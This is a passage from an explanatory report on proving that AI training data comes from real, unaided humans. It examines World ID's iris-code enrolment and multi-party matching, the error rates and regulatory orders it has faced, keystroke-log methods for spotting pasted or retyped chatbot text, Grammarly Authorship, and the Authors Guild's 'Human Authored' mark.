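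Some of the participants' ideas would also undo the privacy the scheme is meant to provide. To stop people from sharing credentials, participants proposed repeated face or fingerprint scans and blocks on logins from unfamiliar places. One participant wanted several companies to hold synchronised copies of users' documents so that each could notice if another misused them, whereas an issuer in the original proposal would store as little as possible.

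One participant earned much of her income from online studies and had begun to lose places to faster respondents, who she suspected were bots. She hoped verification would improve her chances. Verification might remove accounts that one person had opened in bulk, but it would not remove verified people who use agents.

### Work histories and demographic profiles

Buyers of human feedback often need a record of each rater's work as well as proof that each rater is a distinct person. Peer prediction, for example, needs many judgments from each rater. A per-service pseudonym preserves this record. Marta's pseudonym on the labelling platform is 13 and will still be 13 next year, so the platform can track her speed, her agreement with other raters and any earlier warnings.

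A permanent ban is harsher for wrongly accused people. Adler and colleagues note that lasting bans would also apply to users who broke a rule by accident. Contractors on OpenAI projects may never learn what made a reviewer suspect them of using AI. With a credential, an honest contractor who lost an account could not open another on that platform.

Unlinkability prevents a platform from learning how an annotator behaved elsewhere. If one platform catches an annotator copying a chatbot, that person can join the next as a newcomer with a clean record. A developer that buys from several suppliers can also count the same person more than once. Nvidia used two companies for HelpSteer3. If both had accepted personhood credentials, someone who worked for both would have had a different pseudonym at each, and Nvidia would have counted two raters. A common pseudonym would reveal the overlap, but it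 would also link the person's work across the two companies, which the design is supposed to prevent.

Profiles create a different difficulty. A developer may want native speakers of Korean, or doctors, and a bare personhood credential shows neither. Adler and colleagues allow holders to add other attested facts, such as where they studied or live. Each fact can be true and nameless, and the combination can still identify someone. Take an issuer with a million holders, and suppose that 1% speak Korean, 0.5% of those are doctors, and 18% of those are in their thirties:

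$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 \times 0.18 = 9$$

Proving all three facts narrows a rater from one of a million people to one of nine. Two platforms that both hold such a profile could reasonably guess that it belongs to the same person, even if the pseudonyms differ. The AEPD's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* raises a related concern about the wallet, that services and issuers could combine what they know to infer an identity that none of them had alone.

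Platforms that pay people for their work often learn their names anyway. Mayrhofer and colleagues exclude any use for which the law requires a real name, and Outlier already collects contractors' identity documents and tax details. A credential could still help such a platform enforce one account per person, but it would hide little from the platform. It suits unpaid voting, such as Arena's, better because no names are needed for payment. But Arena's users cast only a few votes each on average, too few to judge whether a given user votes carefully.

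## World ID and its iris scans

World ID is the largest scheme that grants personhood credentials based on a biometric scan. Sam Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania conceived it, and the company Tools for Humanity builds the scanner, a football-sized sphere called the Orb. The project opened to the public in 2023 as Worldcoin and is now called World. It gave a cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who let the Orb scan their eyes.

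After the scan, an app on the user's phone works much like Marta's credential, but enrolment is different. Marta's issuer could mark a passport number as used, whereas World makes names and documents optional, according to WorldDAO, which hosts a copy of the project's 2023 white paper. World therefore has to recognise an eye it has scanned before.

Enrolment grew quickly and then slowed. Eightco (2025), a company that invests in WLD, counted 16.9 million verified people in late September 2025, including 1.9 million who had joined in about three weeks. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives 17.9 million for April, with about 1.1 million of them in North America. By July the total was more than 18 million, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. These figures come from World or its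 investors. The slowdown began before July, when The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reported that World was winding down token-driven growth and would rely on paid verification instead.

People had used World ID proofs more than 475 million times by July, or about 26 times each, though the total doesn't show what they used them for. Tinder gives verified users a badge in Japan and the United States, and the e-signature company Docusign is working with World on proof that a signer is human. Zoom opened a World ID check to all its business customers in October 2026. Some of this demand comes from World's own backers. Torpey (2026) points out in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that two of the first firms lined up for the Zoom check, or their crypto arms, had bought WLD.

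According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people who have never visited an Orb can use the app to offer "Proof of Presence", which is based on a quick phone check instead of an iris scan. Only "Proof of Human", which requires an Orb, is meant to show that someone is a distinct person.

### From an eye to 12,800 bits

The Orb photographs the face and both irises, the irises in near-infrared light. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* describes how software turns an iris picture into an iris code. The software finds the pupil, iris, eyelids and eyelashes, and rejects blurred pictures. It then unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels differences in pupil width and distance from the camera. Filters measure the pattern of light and dark at each point on a grid, and the code keeps only two bits per point, which record the signs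 of the responses but not their strength. Brighter light or a slight blur therefore changes few bits.

The code has 12,800 bits per eye, according to Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, a paper by engineers at World and two partner companies. A second string of bits, the mask, marks places where something like an eyelash hid the iris. To compare two codes, the software ignores the masked bits and calculates the share of the rest that differ:

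$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{usable bits that differ}}{\text{usable bits}}$$

If 10,000 bits are usable and 2,000 differ, the distance is 0.20, which is about typical for two pictures of the same eye from different visits. Codes from different eyes agree only by chance, like two series of coin tosses, so their distance is close to 0.5. Because people tilt their heads, the software tries 31 rotations of each new code and keeps the best match, which lowers the average for different eyes to 0.45. World sets its threshold for a match somewhere between 0.30 and 0.38.

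### A database in three pieces

World must compare a newcomer's iris codes with everyone else's to find out whether that person has enrolled before. At first, Tools for Humanity did this on its own server. Anyone who stole or misused a database of these codes could recognise people by their eyes for the rest of their lives. World now splits each code among several organisations, which use secure multi-party computation to compare the codes without seeing them.

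Bloemen and colleagues first replace each 0 with 1, each 1 with −1, and each masked bit with 0. Multiplying two codes place by place then gives 1 for each agreement and −1 for each disagreement. For the pair above, these products add up to 8,000 − 2,000 = 6,000, and a high enough sum means a match.

The next step hides each number on a random straight line. Suppose a number in the new code is 1. The Orb picks a line that starts at 1 and rises by 5 at each step, so its heights after one, two and three steps are 6, 11 and 16. Each of the three computing parties receives one height. A single point tells its holder nothing, because lines through it can start anywhere. A stored −1 might lie on a line that rises by 2, with heights 1, 3 and 5. Each party multiplies its own two numbers:

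| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New number (1) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Stored number (−1) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Product | 6 | 33 | 80 |

The products lie on a curve whose starting value is three times the first product, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that is 18 − 99 + 80 = −1, which equals 1 × −1, so the two bits disagree. The real system uses remainders, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the bit, and adds up the products for the whole code. The parties don't reveal the sum either, because they compare it with the threshold while it is still split into shares.

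Because two heights are enough to draw the line, any two of the three parties could reconstruct the codes by pooling their shares. The design assumes that they won't and that each party follows the protocol, although Bloemen and colleagues say they can adapt it to parties that cheat. Security therefore depends as much on who runs the computers as on the mathematics. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) names the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea and a centre at UC Berkeley as operators. They have less reason to collude than divisions of one company would.

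The system has changed several times. Least Authority's *World* (2024), an outside security audit, covers a second version that raised the number of parties from two to three. A 2025 upgrade hid the masks as well and limited the output to match or no match, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. The upgraded system can make 50 million comparisons a second, so searching 18 million people takes about a third of a second if one comparison covers one enrolled person.

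The Orb signs and encrypts the photographs, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy within seconds. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* concludes, "This means you alone have a copy of your personal data." That is a fair description of the photographs, but the computing parties keep the pieces of the iris code, because otherwise the same person could enrol again the next day. There is therefore a database, though no single organisation can read it. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) is imprecise in reporting that World's cryptography avoids a central database of individuals.

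The cryptographer Matthew Green looked through World's documentation and code in 2023, before the company split the iris codes. *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* reports fewer red flags than Green expected, but distinguishes the risk of careless mistakes from the risk of later business decisions. Splitting the iris codes reduces the first risk more than the second, because World chose the parties that compute on them and can change the system again.

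### The chance of refusing a newcomer

Any biometric search sometimes confuses two people. If a comparison with one enrolled person produces a false match with probability *f*, a newcomer avoids it with probability 1 − *f*. To enrol, the newcomer has to avoid a false match with all *N* people already in the database, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is:

$$P(\text{refused}) = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

The formula treats the comparisons as independent. Even a very small *f* becomes a problem as the database grows:

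| People enrolled | *f* = 1 in a million | *f* = 1 in 100 million | *f* = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 18 million | over 99.99% | 16% | 0.002% |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

A scanner that confuses one pair of people in a million would be excellent for unlocking phones, but World has to compare each new person with every existing member. At its current membership, that error rate would make it wrongly reject almost everyone who tried to sign up.

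WorldDAO puts the probability that two different eyes score below 0.38 at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 6 million. On that figure, a search using one eye would refuse 94% of newcomers at 18 million enrolled. Treating a match on either eye as a match would be worse still. World's white paper therefore concludes that both eyes must match before the system refuses someone. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the probability is the square of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is about the false-match rate of 1 in 40 trillion that WorldDAO gives:

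| What counts as a match | False-match rate | Refused at 18 million | Refused at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| Both eyes | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5,000 |

With the both-eyes rule, the expected number of people wrongly refused by the time membership reaches *N* is roughly *fN*²/2. That comes to about four people so far, and about 800,000 if the whole world enrolled. They would be hard to help because their scans would look like those of someone trying to enrol twice, and World holds no name or document that could distinguish the two cases.

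The combined false-match rate depends heavily on whether the two eyes' errors are independent. Suppose, using an invented number, that when one eye produces a false match, the other also does one time in a thousand, perhaps because both pictures are poor. The combined rate is then 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. At 18 million members, World would wrongly refuse 0.3% of newcomers, which would be tolerable, but at 8 billion it would refuse 72%.

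World's published test cannot settle this. The system made no mistakes on 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people. Even if every pair had been an independent comparison of different eyes, a perfect score would only rule out error rates above about 1 in 830,000 at 95% confidence. The pairs were not independent, since 303 people form only 45,753 pairs of different people. WorldDAO acknowledges that the project needs larger and more diverse datasets.

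Better evidence comes from *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005), which compared 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East, taken from people of 152 nationalities. It found a false-match rate below 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. If the rate were 1 in 200 billion, a search with one eye would wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 11,000 when World had 18 million members, and 4% when it had 8 billion. Daugman invented the iris code, and the images came from cameras other than the Orb's, but the result makes it plausible that iris scans can tell apart far more people than World has enrolled.

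The opposite error, a false non-match, matters more to someone who buys data. The system fails to recognise a person who has enrolled before and grants them a second World ID. The probability of this doesn't grow with the database, because only a match with the person's own earlier code would reveal the repeat enrolment. But the both-eyes rule roughly doubles it, since a failure on either eye is now enough. WorldDAO lists three systems for comparison, with per-eye false non-match rates of 0.014%, 0.5% and 4.5%. If errors in the two eyes are independent, 1,000 people who each tried once to enrol again would obtain about 0.3, 10 or 88 extra credentials. World said in 2023 that its algorithm performed about as well as the first of these systems. The listed rates don't cover people who try to deceive the scanner.

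### World IDs for sale

A person who cannot get a second World ID can still pay someone else for theirs. In May 2023, before the public launch, news outlets reported that buyers in China were paying $30 or less for World IDs verified by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. World acknowledged hundreds of suspicious cases. In 2024 police in Singapore were investigating seven people suspected of offering to buy or sell Worldcoin accounts. At the time an account could also receive regular grants of WLD, so many buyers may have wanted the tokens rather than the proof of personhood. No reliable count of sold accounts exists. INSS's *The Orb's Eye*, from the US National Defense University, warns that states could quietly acquire World IDs from unwitting users, though this is not a documented case.

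The uniqueness check can't prevent such sales, so World's main response is to check the holder again later. WorldDAO's *World ID Implementing PoP at Scale* lists authentication, recovery, revocation and expiry as tasks separate from detecting duplicates. For authentication, World introduced Face Auth in 2024. The phone takes a live selfie and compares it with the signed photograph from the Orb, so a stranger who has only bought the account should fail the check.

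Account recovery may also depress the market for accounts, because buyers can't be sure of keeping an account if the seller can recover it. World improved account recovery in the version of World ID that it announced in April 2026.

Zoom's version is stricter. It compares the Orb's photograph, the selfie and the video other people on the call see, and displays a "Human" badge. Torpey reports that one check lasts 24 hours by default and that an employer can extend this to 30 days. The comparison shows that the face on screen is the one the Orb photographed, but it can't confirm the person's name because the Orb doesn't collect names, so the employer must still know whose account it is.

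Labelling work rarely involves video. A platform could ask for a selfie before every session, which would catch somebody who had bought an account outright. It would be less effective against the arrangement that AlgorithmWatch found at Outlier, where account owners share the pay with a tasker, because those owners are still available and have a reason to cooperate. More frequent checks would make account sharing less convenient, but they would also inconvenience honest annotators.

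### Agents that carry a person's proof

In March 2026 World began letting verified people pass their proof to software. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, describes the product, AgentKit, as a way for bots to "borrow a person's humanity". AgentKit was initially a toolkit for developers. Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans* reports that World opened it to individuals in June, for use with agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

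A person with a verified World ID registers an agent under it. When the agent reaches a website that supports the system, the site can request proof that a person is behind the agent, alongside or instead of a payment. One person may register several agents, according to Blockchain News. If Marta runs 40 agents and a shop allows two concert tickets per person, the shop can recognise that all 40 belong to the same person and sell them two tickets in total. World argues that sites will increasingly need such limits, because the number of agents can keep growing while the number of people cannot. This is a reasonable answer to a Sybil attack, and it lets a site admit useful agents without letting in an unlimited number.

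But a delegated proof shows only that an agent is acting for a person, not that the person did the work. If one of Marta's agents compares two chatbot answers and enters −2, the proof is valid and the platform can be confident that she has cast only one vote, but she may never have seen either answer. Of the four conditions for human origin, the proof supports distinctness but not presence at the time or unaided work.

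World also offers evidence for a stronger claim, that a person approved a particular step. A tool built with the software company Vercel lets a developer pause an automated process until a verified human responds, and it records the response. This may be exactly the evidence a bank wants for a transfer, but it is less useful for training data, because somebody can approve 500 machine-made grades with one tap.

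Supporters see accountability as the main benefit. An engineer at the World Foundation links World ID to accountability in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*. World ID's privacy limits this accountability, since a site that doesn't know Marta's name can refuse her agents but can hardly sue her. The site can also do nothing about an agent she never registers.

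### Has anyone used World ID to collect human data?

World has used its own network for surveys. One, about AI and online romance, had more than 90,000 participants, and World called it the largest "human-only" online survey of its kind. The evidence doesn't fully support "human-only," because verified people can still submit a chatbot's answers. The participants had also chosen to join World, so they don't represent the public.

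There is no public evidence that a labelling company or an AI developer has required World ID for labelling work or for collecting preference data. Two hackathon prototypes come closest. ETHGlobal's *Quali* describes a marketplace where companies pay verified people to choose between versions of a design, an advertisement or a text. These choices are effectively preference data, and the project won a prize from World. Participants had to be distinct people, which would stop one person from voting repeatedly for the same logo. But paying for each poll gave people a reason to answer as many as possible with little thought.

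The other prototype, PureSapiens, was meant specifically for AI training data. According to its description, published by the blockchain company Chainlink, World ID "guarantees human origin" and a public record shows how each batch was selected. The record could be good evidence of integrity, but text pasted from ChatGPT would get the same permanent record as text the verified person wrote.

The lack of real customers may have practical causes. Platforms would have to pay fees under World's new business model. World's 18 million members are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a search for Hungarian-speaking doctors among them might well find nobody. Many annotators also live in countries where the authorities have stopped World from scanning.

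### What regulators and courts ordered

World has faced orders on several continents. The authorities objected to different things, and the orders range from a temporary stop to a permanent closure:

| Authority and date | Order | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's data protection authority, March 2024 | Stop collecting data for up to three months and block existing data | Complaints about poor information, minors and withdrawal of consent |
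| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, May 2024 | Stop scanning | Collection "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Bavaria's data protection authority, December 2024 | Offer deletion that complies with EU law | Users' right to have data erased |
| Brazil's data protection authority, January 2025 | Stop paying for scans | Payment interferes with free consent |
| Indonesia's communications ministry, May 2025 | Suspend the service | Suspected breaches of registration rules |
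| Kenya's High Court, May 2025 | Delete biometric data collected in Kenya | Consent obtained through inducement |
| The Philippines' National Privacy Commission, October 2025 | Stop processing data | Tokens were "undue influence" |
| Colombia's data protection authority, October 2025 | Close the operation permanently | Flaws in how World obtained consent |

Torpey summarises the decisions in Kenya, Hong Kong and the Philippines. The most common objection is that World bought people's consent. Data protection laws generally require consent to be freely given, and a poor person who is offered money for an iris scan may not feel free to refuse. World's supporters could reply that adults can judge for themselves and that people accept payment for many things, including medical trials, but the authorities argued that a biometric scan is unusually hard to undo. *Orb to Oversight*, an explanation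 of the Philippine order, stresses this irreversibility. People can't replace an iris as they would a leaked password.

World has removed part of the problem by winding down its token rewards, but it hasn't stopped rewarding people altogether. For a limited time in 2026, Tinder users in some countries who verified with an Orb received five free Boosts, a paid feature that makes a profile more prominent. This is a much weaker inducement than cash because five Boosts are unlikely to sway someone who can't pay the rent. Pressure from an employer could be stronger than the Boosts. World offers in its sales material to set up an Orb in a customer's office so that "any employee" can verify. An employee whose manager wants a badge on every call may find it as hard to refuse as someone who needs the money.

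The dispute in Bavaria concerns deletion. World appealed, arguing that splitting the codes makes them anonymous, so EU data protection law would no longer apply to them. No single party can read a code, which supports World's argument, but the parties together can still recognise a person who returns to an Orb, which is the system's purpose. If the law treats the pieces as personal data, users can demand their deletion, and a person whose pieces are deleted can enrol again as a new user. World introduced a deletion option in 2024, with a waiting period before the deletion takes effect. The Kenyan order protects people who never gave valid consent, but it has the same side effect on a larger scale, because once the codes are deleted, World can no longer detect whether any of those people enrols a second time.

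Some complaints concerned World's conduct and were easier to fix. Regulators accused it of collecting biometrics without properly checking ages, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi party computation system*. Portugal ordered World to stop for 90 days in March 2024, partly because minors had been enrolling, and World then added age checks at its Orbs. In March 2024 it also stopped offering to store users' images, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage*, and in May it deleted its old system for checking iris codes.

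World also fought some of the orders. In Spain a court refused to lift the ban, and World agreed not to operate there while the Bavarian authority finished its investigation. In Brazil the regulator rejected a request to reconsider, and World paused its scans. World's general defence is that outsiders can check its claims. "Everything is open source and auditable," its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune in October 2026. This helps show what happens to the data, but it does not answer the Hong Kong commissioner, who objected to collecting the images at all, or the authorities who objected to how World persuaded people to give them.

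Coinlive reports that World now plans to concentrate on a limited number of cities, including San Francisco and New York, and on locations in the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea, while reducing its physical presence elsewhere. Germany is the only country in the table that is part of this plan.

This geography would be a serious obstacle for a labelling platform. Many of the taskers AlgorithmWatch interviewed were in Kenya, where the court found World's methods of obtaining consent unlawful. If Outlier required a World ID, honest Kenyan annotators might have to travel abroad to get one, or work through the account of someone who already had one. Bringing Orbs back to Nairobi would raise the question of consent again, even if World offered no tokens. Workers who must have an iris scan before they can earn anything have a financial reason to agree, and a court that objected to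 a one-off payment in WLD might object to that too.

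## Records of how a text was written

World ID can show that an annotator is a distinct person, but not how that person wrote a particular answer. Software that records the text as it is being written gives better evidence of this. A reader can check the record to see whether the text was written with pauses and corrections, as human writing usually is, or added in finished blocks.

In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used a logging program that runs inside a web page. For every key press and mouse click, the program records the time, the cursor position, the pause since the previous event and the exact change to the text. It distinguishes typing from deleting and pasting. It covers only the page's input fields, so it would not record the use of a chatbot in another tab.

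Researchers divide such a log into bursts, which are stretches of typing between pauses of, by convention, at least two seconds. They then look for patterns that differ between composing and copying, though each pattern can have another cause:

| Pattern in the log | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses before sentences | The writer is planning | The writer is reading a chatbot's next sentence |
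| Deletions, and insertions into earlier passages | The writer is revising | The writer is rewording a model's answer |
| Steady typing with few changes | The writer is copying a text | The writer is typing up their own handwritten draft |
| 900 characters arriving at once | The writer pasted a model's answer | The writer dictated, or pasted their own draft |

### Grammarly Authorship

Grammarly, a company whose software corrects and rewrites text, launched a tool called Authorship in August 2024, mainly for students who want to show that they wrote their own essays. The writer switches it on in a blank document, such as one in Microsoft Word or Google Docs. According to Manila Bulletin's *Grammarly launches Grammarly Authorship to enable transparency in writing assignments*, Authorship classifies text as typed by a human, generated or modified by AI, pasted from a known or unknown source,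 or edited by a spellchecker. Authorship also records the total writing time and the number of sessions.

The writer decides whether to share the resulting report. St. John's University's *How do I view a student's Grammarly Authorship submission?* lists what teachers can check: a summary, the text coloured by category, details of the sources, and a replay of the writing. An honest student can answer an accusation much better with this report than with a detector's score.

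Grammarly vouches for the report, so the reader has to trust its software to label each passage correctly, and the software has made mistakes. In November 2025, Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* criticised the tool. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, replied within a week that it was changing how reports display "Humanized" text and working to label text from Google's Gemini correctly. Teachers could not have discovered either problem from the earlier reports alone.

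Grammarly presents Authorship as an alternative to AI detection, but Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship* notes that it also flags text that may be AI-written, so it relies partly on the kind of guess it is meant to replace. A more basic limit is that "typed by a human" describes only how the text entered the document. If a student reads an answer from a phone and types it in, the label is accurate even though the student didn't compose the answer. Authorship's report also doesn't prove that the student, rather than a friend, did the typing.

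### Catching pasted text

Pasting is the easiest behaviour to detect. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flagged participants who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. Researchers used it in three studies on Prolific in 2025, with 928 participants, and checked each flagged answer by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter them. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. The 9% doesn't include anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and it may include some people who dictated their own answers.

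Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, studied 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They had no recordings of people pasting a whole answer and lightly editing it, so they simulated 400. Their classifier detected nearly all of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged only one of the real ones. A simpler rule, which flagged any burst of more than 511 characters, caught 97% of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones. The scores are high partly because the researchers specified the behaviour that the classifier had to find.

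The classifier was much worse at distinguishing writers who had accepted several suggestions from those who had accepted few or none. Davalos and Zhang regard this as desirable in schools that permit some AI use, but it is a serious gap for a developer who has paid for unaided work. Because GPT-3's suggestions came through the editor, the researchers could trace every character, and they found that 93% of the model's characters remained in the final text. A developer could use the same method to measure how much a person had edited a model's draft, but only if the model's text entered through software that labelled it.

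### Composing versus retyping

Someone who retypes a model's answer leaves a keystroke for every character, so evidence of copying has to come from the rhythm of the typing. Crossley and colleagues collected 4,992 essays from Mechanical Turk workers before the release of ChatGPT, chose 500 with high marks, and had workers retype them. A classifier distinguished composing from copying with 99% accuracy. People who composed paused more before words and sentences, deleted more and made more insertions. But the copyists had been told to copy, so they had no reason to disguise it.

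Rewording a chatbot's answer is harder to detect from keystrokes than copying it. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 Korean students answer questions on their own, by rewording ChatGPT's answers, and by copying its answers word for word. Depending on the method, the classifiers recognised 94 to 100% of the copied work, 71 to 87% of the reworded work and 83 to 95% of the work students wrote on their own. Eighteen people who saw only the finished texts recognised 42% of the reworded ones, when guessing would have given 33%.

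The method that was best at recognising honest work still flagged 4.8% of it, along with 84.8% of the reworded work. If 5% of a company's annotators reword a chatbot's answers and the rest work honestly, the share of flagged annotators who really used a chatbot is:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.848}{0.05 \times 0.848 + 0.95 \times 0.048} \approx 48\%$$

Slightly more than half of those flagged would be innocent. The result could be worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Roh and colleagues trained classifiers on the timing of individual keys in easy questions and tested them on hard ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 72%. Classifiers that used pauses and bursts were more accurate, at 81 to 87%.

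Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, uses a measure of whether people type more slowly where the text is more complex. (Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company.) The measure is a rank correlation. With *n* passages, and *d* as the difference between a passage's rank for complexity and its rank for slowness, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

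It is 1 if the ranks match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Condrey reports values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. An invented example with five passages gives values in both ranges:

| Complexity rank | Slowness rank, composing | Slowness rank, copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 (most complex) | 4 | 3 |
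| ***ρ*** | **0.5** | **0.1** |

The two writers differ only in the first and last passages, so one distraction could make an honest writer look like a copyist in a text this short. A distraction matters less over a whole essay. On data from 4,971 writers, a classifier using seven keystroke features scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was tested on writers who were not in its training data, which is a fairer test than using the same people for both.

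None of these figures applies well to people determined to cheat. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that someone who retypes a model's text at a natural pace could escape timing-based detection entirely. Software can also imitate typing. Ferlazzo (2026) reports on a newer study by Kumar's group, which added 90 participants, in *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*. Forged keystroke patterns fooled some of the study's classifiers until the researchers trained the classifiers to resist them. That training may not help against a new kind of forgery, and Kumar cautions that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself.

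### What a click leaves behind

Writing an essay produces thousands of keystrokes, but a preference label may take one click, and many other labels take nearly as little input. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) collected 9,587 judgments of Reddit posts from 321 people on Prolific. Raters chose one of three levels of distress, said whether the writer was seeking support if there was any distress, and marked their confidence as high or low. Each judgment therefore took at most three clicks and had ten possible combinations of answers, or 3.3 bits.

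A log could also record how long the page was open, whether the rater scrolled and whether they copied anything. These details can discredit a label. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who enters −2 after 15 seconds probably hasn't read both. But a long delay is weak evidence of unaided work, because a rater who takes four minutes may have spent them thinking carefully, consulting a chatbot or taking a break.

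Asking raters for a written explanation, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3, gives the software some typing to record. However, a rater can adopt a chatbot's verdict and then write two sentences defending it. The pauses and revisions would be evidence that the rater wrote the explanation, but not that the rater made the choice. Two sentences are also very little text for the rhythm measures.

### Monitoring software

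To learn more about a click, a labelling company has to record what else happens on the annotator's computer. Employee-monitoring software can log which programs are open and when the person is active, and some products take regular screenshots. This could reveal a chatbot in another window, but not one on a phone. An annotator may also be able to turn the software off, as the retail expert Dzieza interviewed did.

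Little is public about what the software on annotators' computers records or how often it catches anyone. The labelling company holds the recordings and vouches for the work, so a developer who buys the labels has to accept the company's word unless it shares the recordings, which would expose the annotators to another organisation.

Recording also conflicts with the anonymity that personhood credentials offer. People can be recognised by their typing rhythm, so two platforms that both log keystrokes might link Marta's accounts even though her pseudonyms differ. Condrey's system rounds keystroke times to five milliseconds to limit this risk. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to record only patterns, such as whether text was typed or pasted, and nothing sensitive. That protects annotators better than a full replay, but it leaves a wrongly accused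 person with less evidence.

Annotators with disabilities are at particular risk of being wrongly accused of pasting text. Dictation produces whole sentences with few or no keystrokes, so it can look like pasting. A manual check may make this worse by correctly confirming that the person didn't type the text. Word-prediction software can also insert several letters at once. These annotators may have to disclose a disability to keep their jobs. People writing in a second language also pause differently, so a classifier trained mainly on native speakers may treat them unfairly.

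The software may deter some cheating even if it catches little. Roh and colleagues cite a programming course in which students had to submit keystroke logs. Students felt less tempted to plagiarise, and plagiarism fell slightly. Most viewed the system positively, but some reported anxiety and worries about privacy.

Davalos and Zhang set four conditions for using such records in education: tell people what the software logs, show them the same timeline that the instructor sees, treat a flag only as the start of a conversation, and measure false alarms in different groups beforehand. On OpenAI projects, reviewers must not tell suspects what raised suspicion. That rule would violate the second condition, and dismissing someone based on a flag would violate the third.

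A limited log is probably justified for long written answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that experts can earn $150 an hour or more for training AI, so a pasted answer can be an expensive fraud. Davalos and Zhang found that logs containing none of the text, updated as rarely as every 45 seconds, would be enough to detect wholesale pasting. Continuous screenshots are much harder to justify for protecting a one-click label, because they intrude far more and still reveal little about how the annotator chose.

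### "Human Authored"

A declaration avoids this intrusion because it requires no record of how the author worked. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025. It opened the scheme to other authors in March 2026, by which time more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. Similar schemes followed in Britain and Canada. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books in the British scheme after six months. The Writers' Union of Canada started its own in late November.

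The rules for the mark in the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* are more precise than most bans on AI. People must have written all but a trifling amount of the text. Authors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, but not to rewrite full sentences. They may also use it for an index or a title, and for brainstorming only at a very high level. Using AI to develop plot or characters goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if none of its wording remains.

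The author vouches for the book by signing a licence agreement. The Guild verifies each author's identity, limits how many new titles they can register in a year, and charges non-members $10 per title. It doesn't examine the books, because it knows of no reliable test for AI-generated text. A reader who looks up the registration number in the public database can confirm only that a named person made the promise, so the Guild overstates what the database can do when it claims that anyone can use it to "verify a book's human origins".

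The Guild replies that publishing already depends on such promises. Authors routinely guarantee to publishers that their work is original, and they are liable if it isn't. Misuse of the mark can lead to claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and perhaps fraud. The Guild says these risks will "most certainly" outweigh any benefit, but that depends on the chance of being caught. If using AI saved an author $5,000 and being caught cost $50,000, an author who cared only about money would be deterred only if that chance exceeded 10%.

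*What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a newsletter by one of the Canadian scheme's organisers, complains that critics focus on absolute proof and feed other people's books into unreliable detectors. The complaint is fair, since a promise can be useful without being proof. A published book stays open to scrutiny for years, and its author has a reputation to lose. Annotators make a similar promise when they sign a contract that bans AI, but outsiders rarely see their individual labels, so they have little chance of exposing a false promise.

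## Model collapse and the need for human text

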